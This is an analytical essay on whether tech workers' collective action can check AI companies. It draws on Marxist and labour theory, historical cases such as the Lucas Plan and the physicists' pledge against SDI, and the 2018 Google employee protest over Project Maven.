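# Tech worker collective action as a check on AI development

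## What a check by workers is, and what socialist theory expects of it

Tech worker collective action means steps that technology workers take together, with or without a union, to change what their employers do. Much of it concerns pay, hours and job security. Some of it concerns who may buy a product, what the product may do, how soon it goes on sale and how much the public learns about its dangers. Major disputes over AI products began in 2018, when Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and they have continued through 2026.

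A check is a power to stop, delay, alter or expose a decision by the people who run a company. Boards, investors, customers, courts and regulators already restrain those who run AI companies, and employees could too. A petition or walkout can be judged by whether it amounted to a check. Socialist writers have looked for a historical agent, which is a much larger role. A historical agent is a group whose position and interests make it able and willing to transform society, and since the 1840s many socialist writers have found it in the working class. A few hundred engineers might act as a check by blocking a contract without being able or willing to transform society.

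### Who does the work, and what they can do

AI staff are the researchers and engineers whom AI companies employ directly, and there are not many of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees in total on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which takes the number from the company's registration filing. Data workers label data, rate model answers or moderate content, and mostly work for contractors rather than for the companies that use their labour. The wider tech workforce builds and sells the cloud services, devices and software through which AI reaches its users. Most of these workers don't work on models, but some have also objected to what their employers sell. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites an anonymous letter in which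 Google and Amazon workers pressed both companies to cancel a contract with Israel.

Tech worker organisers have mixed aims. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) reports, from interviews with organisers, that most efforts put fair pay and job security first, especially where workers were in precarious jobs. Many of the same organisers saw ethical responsibility as inseparable from the labour struggle, and wanted to organise around policing, militarism and climate change. One data worker felt powerless on realising that labelled data might have been used in AI-based weapons: "I should be allowed to take my data back." Because the interviewees were already committed to organising, their views are weak evidence of what other tech workers think.

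The forms of action differ mainly in the burden they impose and who bears it. A petition takes little effort and binds the employer to nothing, but management can learn from it how many people care enough to sign, and so roughly how many might take more disruptive action. Refusing a task holds up the work until a manager finds someone else to do it. A strike extends the refusal to all work for a time. In a mass exit, staff leave together or credibly threaten to. Disclosure means giving company information to a journalist, a regulator, a court or the public. Bargaining is the slowest route. Staff negotiate through a representative, normally a union, and the employer generally has to negotiate only after it has recognised the union or the law has obliged it to. Most of these fit the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit", which means leaving or threatening to leave, and "voice", which means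 objecting while staying. In practice voice relies on exit, because an employer has more reason to heed a petition if the people who signed it could easily find other jobs.

Such actions can have four results, which differ greatly in value. Stopping means that the company drops the project or contract. Another firm may then take up the refused work, which is called displacement. If displacement is complete, the stop has changed only who does the work. Delaying means that the project goes ahead later than planned, which matters a good deal if the extra months let a law or a safety test catch up, but very little if nobody uses them. Altering means that the project continues on different terms, such as a narrower use or a written policy. The exact wording matters, because a company can adopt a principle that forbids nothing it wanted to do. Exposing means that employees make a decision known,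 which requires no concession from management. What follows depends on legislators, judges, customers and readers.

### Where workers' power comes from

Sociologists of labour usually start from Erik Olin Wright's distinction between two sources of workers' power, set out in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Associational power comes from the organisations that workers form, chiefly unions and parties, but also works councils or workers' seats on company boards. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economic system, and Wright gave two instances of it, a tight labour market and a strategic place in a key industry. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), Beverly Silver called the power that comes from a tight labour market "marketplace bargaining power" and the power that comes from a strategic place "workplace bargaining power", in a passage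 reproduced in the blog post *Types of Class Power in Beverly Silver* (2009).

Car plants show how workers' location in production can give them power. In *Workers' power under global capitalism*, a review of Silver's book, Selwyn (2007) explains that each workshop makes components that go straight into assembly, because storage costs money. If one workshop stops, the factory stops, and then so do the factories that supply it. A small group of workers can therefore do damage far out of proportion to its size. Software has fewer obvious places where a small group could do this, since a deployed model keeps answering users for at least a while after the engineers walk out.

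Marketplace power is less visible. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) explains that employees who do not fear unemployment can change jobs, and that employers raise pay to keep them because each departure leaves the employer with training costs. Observers attribute this power to AI staff more often than any other. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* draws on the work of Haydn Belfield, who credits AI workers' activism to high demand for a limited supply of talent and to a coherent culture among them.

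Schmalz and colleagues add two further sources. Institutional power consists of rights that workers secured in law or agreements through earlier struggles, and it can outlast the strength that won it. They call it double-edged, since the rules that grant a union rights also limit what it may do. Societal power comes from allies outside the workplace and from winning the public argument, so it is an obvious resource for workers who are easy to replace. It is strongest when the workers' sense of injustice matches what the public already believes.

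Employers can respond to workers' pressure by moving production. In Silver's history of the car industry, as Selwyn summarises it, manufacturers left North America as conflict rose there, moving into Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s and then into Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. Each move brought a period of calm, but militancy in the new plants then climbed to the levels that the companies had left behind. Relocation therefore weakened the workers in the abandoned plants without ending labour conflict in the industry.

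Wright also offers a reason why employers so often fight a union at the start. He plots employers' interests against workers' associational power as a reversed letter J. Employers do best when workers are thoroughly disorganised. As workers organise, employers first lose control over some decisions and are worse off. Past some threshold, further organisation begins to help employers, because a strong union can co-operate on training and its members accept new technology more readily once their jobs are secure. On this model, a company facing its first union drive is on the falling part of the curve, so resisting is rational even if the company would end up better off with a strong union than with a weak one. Wright illustrates this theoretical model with examples but does not test it.

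### When management gives way

Leverage is the cost that workers can impose on an employer, compared with what the employer loses by giving way. A rough formula makes the comparison easier to handle. Suppose staff object to a project and threaten to leave over it. Management gives way when

n × c + r > V + p

where n is the number of staff whom management expects to leave, c the cost of replacing each of them, r the damage to the company's reputation if it carries on, V the value of the project, and p the penalty that customers or the state would impose for dropping it. The left side is the price of going ahead and the right side is the price of stopping.

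Suppose the project is worth $180 million (V), the penalty for dropping it is $30 million (p), the reputational damage is $50 million (r), and replacing each worker costs $2 million (c). The condition can be rearranged as n > (V + p − r) / c, which gives n > 80, so 81 credible departures would be enough to make the company drop the project. If a government threatens to punish the company for withdrawing and p rises to $300 million, the number needed rises to 216, which may be more people than the project employs. If p stays at $30 million but each worker costs only $20,000 to replace, more than 8,000 would have to leave. Workers who are that easy to replace have little hope of winning by leaving. But if they can raise r above $210 million, through the press or the company's customers, nobody has to leave.

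The letters correspond loosely to the kinds of power above. Marketplace power is a large c. Associational power raises n, since one person's threat to resign counts for more when others will follow. Societal power works through r. Public figures that look like values for these variables can be poor estimates. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee passed $6.6 million over twelve months, but that companywide average doesn't estimate c, because most of the revenue would keep coming in the week after any one person resigned.

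The formula is an illustration and leaves out a great deal. Every term is a guess, and management acts on its own guesses, so it may give in to a bluff or ignore a sincere threat. The formula uses the same c for every departure, although losing ten people from a team of twelve may end a project, while losing ten from scattered teams may go unnoticed. It has no term for workers who stay but withhold work, so it excludes strikes, go-slows and refusals (the whole of workplace power). It also omits what workers risk. Someone who resigns may lose salary, unvested shares or a visa, and each person has a reason to hope that colleagues will take the risk instead, which is why n is so hard to raise. The formula covers only the current dispute, but management may refuse a small concession for fear of inviting the next demand, or concede now and restart the project in a year. It treats giving way as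 all or nothing, although management can also alter or delay a project, and it does not apply to exposure, which requires no one to give way. Even when the formula is satisfied, displacement can cancel the result.

Employers can spend money to lower the cost of replacing workers, and they have more reason to do so when skilled workers have strong bargaining power. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx observed that strikes in England had regularly led to the invention and use of new machines. Employers used one of these, an automatic spinning machine called the self-acting mule, to defeat spinners who were then in revolt.

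### Why Marx expected workers to change society

Marx thought the workers would win whatever the outcome of any one dispute. *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), which he wrote with Engels, sets out his reasons as a sequence. Industry gathers workers into ever larger masses. Machinery wipes out the differences between kinds of labour and pushes wages towards the same low level, so workers' interests become alike. Commercial crises make their livelihoods less secure. Workers form unions to keep wages up and mostly lose, but for Marx and Engels the real gain from these fights is the growing union of workers. Railways put workers in different towns in touch, and local disputes merge into a national struggle between classes, which is a political struggle.

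Socialist theory makes two further claims to explain why workers would transform society rather than act only as a strong interest group. The first is that workers own nothing that the existing order protects, so they have no stake in preserving it and can take control of production only by abolishing the present form of property. The second is that they are, or soon will be, the "immense majority". Capitalism therefore produces the class that will overthrow it, "its own grave-diggers".

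In a note added to the *Manifesto* in 1888, Engels defined the proletariat broadly, as wage labourers who own no means of production and must sell their labour power to live. The *Manifesto* lists "the man of science" among those whom capitalism has turned into paid wage labourers. Marx and Engels nevertheless expected little from the middle classes. In their view, small manufacturers, shopkeepers and artisans are conservative because they fight to save their position, and they join the workers only when they expect to become proletarians themselves. A few educated members of the ruling class would also join the workers, out of theoretical understanding. Marx and Engels left the place of salaried experts to later theorists, some of whom wrote about engineers in particular.

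The argument depends on workers becoming more alike, and poorer, so that their common interest outgrows their rivalry. Marx and Engels admit that competition between workers keeps breaking up their organisation. They predict that the organisation will always re-form stronger, and the history of the next century and a half would have to bear this out.

Sharing a position is not enough to make workers act together. In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx describes a mass of people to whom capital has given a common situation and common interests, and who are "already a class as against capital, but not yet for itself". Later Marxists turned the phrase into a standard contrast between a class in itself, which shares a position, and a class for itself, which knows that it does and acts on it. People move from the first condition to the second through the experience of combining. A union has to end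 the competition among its members before it can compete with the employer, and in time the members come to value the union more than the wages it was meant to defend. Marx notes that English economists were astonished to see workers give up a good part of their pay to keep their associations going.

Marx's best-known example of a class that failed to organise is the French peasantry, which he discusses in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Napoleon* (1852). Millions of peasant families lived in the same conditions and had the same enemies, but each worked its own plot, was nearly self-sufficient and had little reason to deal with the others. Marx compares them to potatoes in a sack. Without a national bond or political organisation, they could not assert their interest in their own name. They looked to Louis Bonaparte to do it for them, and he became their master.

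### Cohen's objection

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who came out of the Marxist tradition himself, argued that the group Marx had described no longer exists. In the lecture *Equality* he lists the features that socialists once saw in the working class:

1. It was the majority of society.
2. It produced society's wealth.
3. It was the exploited part of society.
4. It was the needy part of society.
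5. It had nothing to lose from revolution.
6. It could and would transform society.

The last two depend on the others. Workers had nothing to lose because they were so needy. They could transform society because they were the majority and the producers, and they were willing to because they had nothing to lose. Cohen grants that no single set of people ever had the first four features in full, but there was enough overlap for the belief to survive, helped by some enthusiasm and a bit of self-deception.

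Cohen thinks this overlap has gone. Advanced societies still contain key producers, exploited people and people in dire need, but these are now largely different people, and no group has both a compelling interest in socialism and a ready capacity to bring it about. He argues that more sophisticated technology reduced and divided the industrial working class, whereas Marx had expected it to become larger and more uniform. If "working class" is redefined to mean everyone who sells their labour, then perhaps most people belong to it, but Cohen calls that fact, if it is one, "entirely boring", because the features would still belong to largely different people.

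Two old socialist complaints conflict when they no longer belong to the same people. "I made this, so I should have it" is based on production. "I need this, or I will suffer without it" is based on need, and is the only one of the two that a person too ill to work can make. Cohen sees this difficulty in a politics that unites manual workers with highly educated technical producers against those who produce nothing. He finds examples in the British Labour leader Harold Wilson's rhetoric of 1964 and in Tony Blair's later enthusiasm for computers, and remarks that some of the high fliers in such an alliance could hardly count as exploited.

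Cohen rejects the reply that the features still coincide on a world scale, in Indian steel mills and Korean electronics factories. He accepts that workers there are exploited and needy, but denies that they are a majority in societies that remain largely agrarian. He also denies that capital depends on any particular group of them, since a transnational company can take on and discard workforces at will. This second claim has held up much better than the first, which dates from the 1990s and is out of date for China at least, where most people now live in cities. Cohen also sees a problem of sympathy between workers. He asks how a Boeing technician in Seattle could envisage "getting together" with a labourer on an Indian tea plantation, and answers that the better-off worker would have to respond to a moral appeal, because shared interest would not be enough.

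A coalition is still possible, and Cohen describes a "rainbow" majority of low-paid workers, the unemployed and people who suffer other kinds of oppression. But its members would need reasons to join beyond their own situation, so socialists would have to argue for their principles in a way that Marx thought unnecessary. Cohen's argument is also about transforming a whole society, and a group that lacks most of the six features could still have enough leverage to stop a contract.

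### Five tests

Marx's account and Cohen's objection to it reduce to five tests of whether a group could be a historical agent.

- Position: can the group halt or seriously disrupt something on which its employer, or society, depends? This is structural power, and it takes in Cohen's features of production and numbers.
- Interest: would its members gain from a transformed society, and how much would they lose on the way? Exploitation, need and having nothing to lose all belong here. The answer can be mixed for one and the same person. Wright (1984) placed managers in "contradictory locations", in the working class because they work for a wage under capitalists and in the capitalist class because they control the work of others. Shares complicate it further. In his later model of class compromise Wright assumed that no worker owns any stock, and called the assumption unrealistic.
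- Unity: do the people concerned treat one another as being on the same side, across differences of pay, employer and country? Cohen's technician and tea labourer are the hard case.
- Organisation: do they have lasting bodies that can take a decision and carry it out, or does each protest start again from nothing? This is associational power, and the French peasants had none.
- Aim: do they want to change who controls production, or do they want better pay, one contract cancelled, or a safer product from the same owners?

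A check requires much less. Workers need only a position strong enough to hurt one employer, enough unity and organisation to last through one dispute, and an aim no wider than the decision in question. People with a good deal to lose can meet these conditions if they are willing to risk some of what they have.

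## Engineers as a political force before AI, 1921 to 1986

Marx and Engels said little about salaried experts, whose numbers grew as large firms separated the running of machinery from the management of money. The American economist Thorstein Veblen asked whether these experts could do what Marx had expected of industrial workers. Stabile (1987), in *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy*, finds that Veblen treated workers as the agents of social change in his earlier works and later turned to engineers, each time in response to activism in that group.

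### Veblen's strike of technicians

*The Engineers and the Price System* (Veblen, 1921) described modern industry as a single system in which coal, steel, power and transport depend on one another. Veblen argued that only engineers understand this system well enough to keep it running, yet they work for owners who profit by holding output below what the machinery could produce, because a larger supply would lower prices. He called this restriction sabotage. He also repeated estimates that engineers with a free hand could raise output by 300 to 1,200 per cent, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had measured the possible gain.

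Unlike Marx's workers, Veblen's engineers are reasonably comfortable, and their grievance is waste. Veblen thought the younger ones were becoming class-conscious about it. He also thought engineers were better placed to act than the unions, because they were few and much alike. The unions bargained over price like any other business interest, and their members were too many and too varied to act together. Veblen wrote that a general strike of technicians would involve a tiny fraction of one per cent of the population and would swiftly bring down the old order.

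In the last essay Veblen explained why he did not expect it soon. He still held that technicians could cripple the country's industry within a few weeks. But to run it afterwards, they would need the public's tolerance and the active support of workers in transport and basic industry, and they had neither. Americans trusted businessmen and thought technicians were cranks. The skilled trades had their own rival unions and hardly any contact with engineers. The engineers themselves worked separately, under managers who could fire them, and were mostly "fairly contented subalterns". Of the five tests of a historical agent, they met the one on position but failed those on unity and organisation.

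### A new working class in France

Forty years later the question came up again among French socialists, some of whom thought automation was changing the working class. In 1963 the sociologist and activist Serge Mallet published *La nouvelle classe ouvrière* ("The New Working Class"). The name referred to people "integrated into the most advanced production processes" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *New Working Class*), such as technicians in oil refineries and electronics firms. Mallet thought automation made workers more skilled, because automated plants needed technicians who understood the whole process, whereas Marx had expected machinery to strip workers of their skills. The technicians were fairly well paid, and their skills tied them to one firm, so their future depended on how that firm invested and organised production. Mallet concluded that they would demand a say in these decisions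 and that wages alone would not satisfy them.

André Gorz, an Austrian-born philosopher and journalist in Paris, took a similar view in *Strategy for Labor* (1964). He argued that firms need technicians and researchers who can think independently, but give them no say in the purposes their abilities serve. Gorz expected their frustration to become a demand for control, which a pay rise would not satisfy.

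The theory relied on an optimistic view of automation. Critics replied that a new production process does not reliably bring a more skilled workforce, and that its effect on what unions do is indirect at best. The publisher of Rose (1979), a study of French industrial sociology, lists Mallet's idea among the period's "bold but fragile notions". Readers can also easily read later politics into Mallet's book. The interviewer in *Interview de Serge Mallet* (1970) cautioned that the word *autogestion*, or self-management, did not appear in the workers' struggles of 1958 to 1960 that formed the book's background.

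Gorz himself gradually gave up the idea. In the 1970s he came to see factory technology as a source of hierarchy. A hostile obituary on the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a Trotskyist outlet, quotes him on this and concludes that he thought workers' control would change nothing. That may overstate his view, because in the quoted passage he called technology only "apparently" the ultimate cause. But if the machinery itself requires some people to command others, a change of owner will not free those who take the orders, and technicians are an awkward choice to liberate them because many technicians give the orders.

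In *Farewell to the Working Class*, first published in French in 1980, Gorz (1982) argued that science and technology had broken the power of industrial workers, especially skilled ones, and that these workers were no longer central to socialism. He defined work as activity done for someone else, in return for a wage, on the payer's terms and "for a purpose not chosen by the worker". Gorz wrote that workers should now seek "the power no longer to function as a worker". He looked for a new agent of historical change among people only loosely attached to any job, whom he called a "non-class". He had earlier wanted technicians to choose the purpose of their work, but by 1980 he no longer expected this in large-scale industry and wanted people to spend less of their lives there.

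### Between capital and labour

Mallet counted technicians as workers, but other Marxists did not. Nicos Poulantzas limited the working class to manual, non-supervisory workers who directly produce surplus value. He put technicians and most office staff in a "new petty bourgeoisie", in the same class as shopkeepers. Wright's *Class Boundaries in Advanced Capitalist Societies* sets out and criticises this theory.

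Erik Olin Wright thought it was a mistake to assign each job to a single class. *Varieties of Marxist Conceptions of Class Structure* (Wright, 1978) distinguishes three things that a person may control at work: investment, the physical means of production, and other people's labour. Capitalists control all three and workers control none. Many salaried staff, including non-managers, fall between the two, in what Wright called "contradictory locations".

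| Position | Investment | Means of production | Other people's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalists | Full | Full | Full |
| Middle managers | Minimal or none | Partial | Partial |
| Technocrats | None | Minimal | Minimal |
| Semi-autonomous employees | None | Minimal | None |
| Workers | None | None | None |

People in these middle positions share some but not all interests with each of two classes. An engineer may therefore side with management in one dispute and with the union in the next. The scheme can explain either choice but cannot predict which one an engineer will make.

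Wright admitted that the boundaries of the semi-autonomous category were unclear. He asked whether specialised knowledge alone gives a person control over their work, and whether they must have some control over what is produced as well as how. The second question matters a great deal for engineers, because they usually decide much about how to build a product but little about whether to build it.

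### The Lucas Plan

In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British defence contractor, tried to win a say over what they built. The company made aircraft systems and equipment, about half of it for military use. Its 18,000 workers belonged to 13 unions in 17 factories, according to Peace News' *The Lucas Aerospace Plan*. Shop stewards, the unions' workplace representatives, formed a joint committee, or "combine", which brought manual and office staff together across the sites. McLoughlin (2017), in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, dates its first meetings to 1969. The company laid off some 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975, and the stewards decided that ordinary union pressure could not protect jobs.

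In November 1974 about 33 of them met Tony Benn, the Labour industry secretary, who encouraged them to draw up their own corporate plan. The combine sent each plant a questionnaire about its existing production and asked for suggestions. Outside experts also contributed ideas. Some proposals revived medical or social products that, according to *The Lucas Plan*, the company had abandoned to concentrate on military contracts.

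The stewards presented their plan in January 1976 above a Fleet Street pub. It was about 200 pages long and listed 150 products, including kidney dialysis machines, heat pumps, a "hobcart" for children with spina bifida and a bus that could also run on railway lines. MayDay Rooms, which holds an archive of the campaign, also lists wind turbines and hybrid power packs. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) put its members' right to work first among the plan's aims. The stewards had begun by looking for a way to avoid redundancy, though many of them also wanted disarmament.

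Management replied three months later that civil and military aircraft were already socially useful, and referred the proposals to local consultation with the unions. It later refused to recognise the combine as an official body. The stewards turned to the government, but Benn had moved to another department, and the ministers now in charge told them to go through official union channels. In practice this meant the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, an umbrella body that did not want an unofficial committee interfering in its dealings with employers. In April 1978 the Confederation declined to recognise the combine, saying its constitution made no provision for such committees. The company would not meet the stewards, and ministers would call a three-way meeting only if the Confederation asked for one.

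McLoughlin found a 1977 paper in which the junior minister Les Huckfield, who had some sympathy for the combine, also raised practical objections. He wrote that a large-scale conversion to civil production would take about five years, and that the company would have to win new markets without destroying jobs at firms already in them. Defence exports, then worth about £850 million a year, also depended on Britain's own forces buying the same equipment.

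Lucas never carried out the plan, and the Conservative government elected in 1979 had no interest in it. The plan's influence lasted longer outside the company. Workers at the arms manufacturer Vickers followed its example, and supporters founded a centre for alternative technology at North London Polytechnic. The plan also gave disarmament campaigners a practical answer to the charge that cutting military spending would put people out of work.

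### The pledge against Star Wars

American physicists in the 1980s tried a narrower approach, withholding their own research. In 1983 Ronald Reagan had proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, officially the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). His administration planned to spend $26 billion over five years on research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). In 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a petition against taking SDI money. Two physicists at the University of Illinois started another, and the campaigns merged into a national pledge.

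In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that a researcher who took part would lend a university's name to the programme while it was seeking prestigious institutions to build support in Congress. Anyone could have refused the money privately, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, but the signers wanted Congress and the public to know about their refusal.

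By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics departments. According to a September 1986 item reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, 57 per cent of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed.

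These are remarkable numbers for a promise to refuse money, but the signers were concentrated among academics. Staff at government and industrial laboratories seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them the pledge would have meant resigning. They instead circulated a milder letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Engineers were also harder to recruit. At Cornell, the director of electrical engineering told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer for whom the programme was a way to pay for semiconductor crystal research and had nothing to do with shooting down missiles.

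The SDI office was not very worried. Simon Worden, special assistant to its chief, replied that only a small percentage of technical and engineering people had signed, and that very little SDI work was basic research anyway. He had an interest in playing the boycott down, but funding trends partly support his view. Physics Today observed that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as signatures accumulated.

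The campaign did win new conditions on SDI funding at Cornell. Physics Today reported that the university would require applicants for SDI money to state in writing that Cornell did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. This addressed the complaint about lending Cornell's prestige to the programme, but the research could still go ahead.

The pledge's effect on Congress is harder to establish. It made it difficult to present scientists as united behind SDI, and in a random survey of 549 physicists, 54 per cent agreed with the signers that the programme was a step in the wrong direction, while 29 per cent disagreed. But 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, much the sort of work that academic signers were refusing to do. Some opponents of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the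 worry about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research.

### Stopping work and choosing what is made

Veblen assumed that engineers who had stopped industry would know what to make when they restarted it. His council of technicians would allocate energy, materials and labour to cut waste, and he excluded businessmen because he believed they could think only of profit. But engineers may know the most efficient way to build both trams and warships, and their training still does not settle how many of each to build. Veblen partly conceded this when he made the council's authority depend on the continuing support of ordinary workers.

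The Lucas stewards had plenty of product ideas but no control over the investment needed to carry them out. A strike might have halted the production of aircraft parts, but it could not have supplied capital or customers for dialysis machines. McLoughlin argues that the stewards relied on the state as their main buyer and paid too little attention to where a market would come from. In a 1983 *Marxism Today* review of a book on the plan, Grahame Thompson thought they should have concentrated on a few products that would sell. He also asked why weapons that defend a country should not count as socially useful. Many trade unionists in the arms industry would have asked the same, and the stewards had no agreed way of settling the question with them.

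The physicists could refuse SDI money, but they could not redirect it. In 1986, funding for SDI and arms-control research was rising at Argonne, a national laboratory that did not design weapons, while support for energy and environmental programmes was declining. Alex DeVolpi, a physicist there, described these trends to colleagues at a meeting covered by Physics Today. An Argonne scientist who turned down missile-defence work would not have increased the energy budget.

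## Google and Project Maven, 2018

The physicists who boycotted SDI turned down money they might have applied for. Google's employees objected in 2018 to a contract their company had already signed, and most of them did not work on it.

The contract was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply AI to video from its drones. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven's software would label people, vehicles and other objects in the video so that analysts knew where to look.

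### What Google supplied, and for how much

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, wanted Google more than any other company. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first tried Google's AI research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, was looking for customers and took the job. Cukor hoped it would provide algorithms to identify objects in drone video and a map to display the results.

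The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline of the work. Google's engineers first worked on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking certain kinds of object, and were considering harder tasks. In October 2017, a team visited a Californian air base to meet the analysts who would use the software. According to Gizmodo, Google nevertheless claimed that it was providing only open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help. If that was true, the Pentagon was paying mainly for engineers to adapt the software, and the engineers could withhold that work in protest.

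Maven's first results were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in the leaked emails from September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team wrote that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She added that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, though it could also mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial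 cloud services. The main contract for that plan, JEDI, was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up the security certification that Google needed for such work, which Black called "priceless".

Google held the Maven contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Greene admitted in an internal note on 8 June 2018 that her $9 million figure had been wrong.

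### From message boards to resignations

Most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing of Maven until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract, when questions about it began to spread on internal message boards. Around then, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed something like it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) relies on four current and former employees for this account. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature. Another said only that the engineers got the feature's scope reduced.

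The "Group of Nine" had little structural power, because the feature was not very difficult to build and Google could easily have found other people to do it. But they were influential engineers, and like-minded colleagues treated them as heroes. Bloomberg's sources saw the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests, so it may have mattered more by setting an example than by stopping work on the feature.

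Two news sites revealed the Maven contract in March. Greene assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018). It opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven at once and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that once the software was delivered, the military could easily use it for the purposes Greene had ruled out. They also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

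The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April. The total was nearly 4,000 by mid-May and had passed 4,000 by June, about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. Google held several debates with speakers on both sides and promised an ethics policy within weeks, but staff were still waiting for it in mid-May.

Academics then published a letter of support. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports more than 90 initial signatories and lists Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had testified to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, as authors. The letter, reproduced in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, repeats the demand to end the contract and adds a demand that Google not use the personal data it collects for military purposes. More than 700 academics had signed by 1 June, and the total later passed 1,000,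 according to the Software Ethics Casebook. Google could not discipline the academics, and it presumably hoped to recruit some of their students.

In May about a dozen employees resigned. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens", but the smaller figure comes from reporters who had talked to the people leaving. Gizmodo, which spoke to several of them, called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," one of them told Gizmodo. In Hirschman's terms, they had tried voice and turned to exit. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that might end in killing. Others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections.

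On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division at its weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract. Staff had asked for immediate cancellation, but The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019 and that Google had not committed to avoiding other military AI contracts.

### What the AI principles ruled out

In the AI principles it published on 7 June, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Greene told customers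 in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google would turn down some government contracts but was still doing everything it could, within the new guidelines, to support the armed forces.

Google's principles fell well short of what the signers had wanted. They had asked for a ban on warfare technology, a term wide enough to cover software that helps analysts find people whom a drone may later attack. Whether Google's wording rules out a technology depends largely on what counts as its principal purpose. Company officials had insisted throughout that Maven was not "offensive", and on that view the principles would not clearly have ruled it out. In early 2019, Google's ethics reviewers approved an arrangement for another company to run some of the Maven work on Google's servers, which hints at how they read the principles.

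### Why management gave way

Under the rough formula for leverage, management gives way when n × c + r > V + p. Figures exist for some of these terms in the Maven case. The closest evidence for the cost of replacing staff is their pay. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites press reports that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock.

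| Term | Evidence from 2018 | Known or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of the project | $15 million over 18 months; perhaps $250 million a year later; a better chance at JEDI | Only the first figure was agreed; the rest were hopes |
| n, departures that management expected | About 12 resignations; about 4,000 signatures | Counts known; expectation guessed |
| c, cost of replacing each person | Pay of $300,000 to $500,000 for new AI specialists | Pay reported; cost guessed |
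| r, damage to reputation | Executives' worries in emails and meetings | Guessed |
| p, penalty for dropping the project | No reported penalty | Guessed, probably low |

Google worked until the contract ended, so it could expect to keep the $15 million, but it gave up the renewal. If the renewal was worth $250 million for one year, each departure cost $1 million, and r and p were zero, giving it up would have made financial sense only if management expected more than 250 departures, or about 6 per cent of the people who signed the letter. With reputational damage of $150 million, the threshold falls to 100. If the renewal was worth only another $15 million, 16 departures would have been enough even without reputational damage. These estimates use revenue, which overstates what the work was worth to Google after costs, and they omit JEDI, which could have outweighed everything else. Given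 these uncertainties, a sensible manager could have decided for or against renewal.

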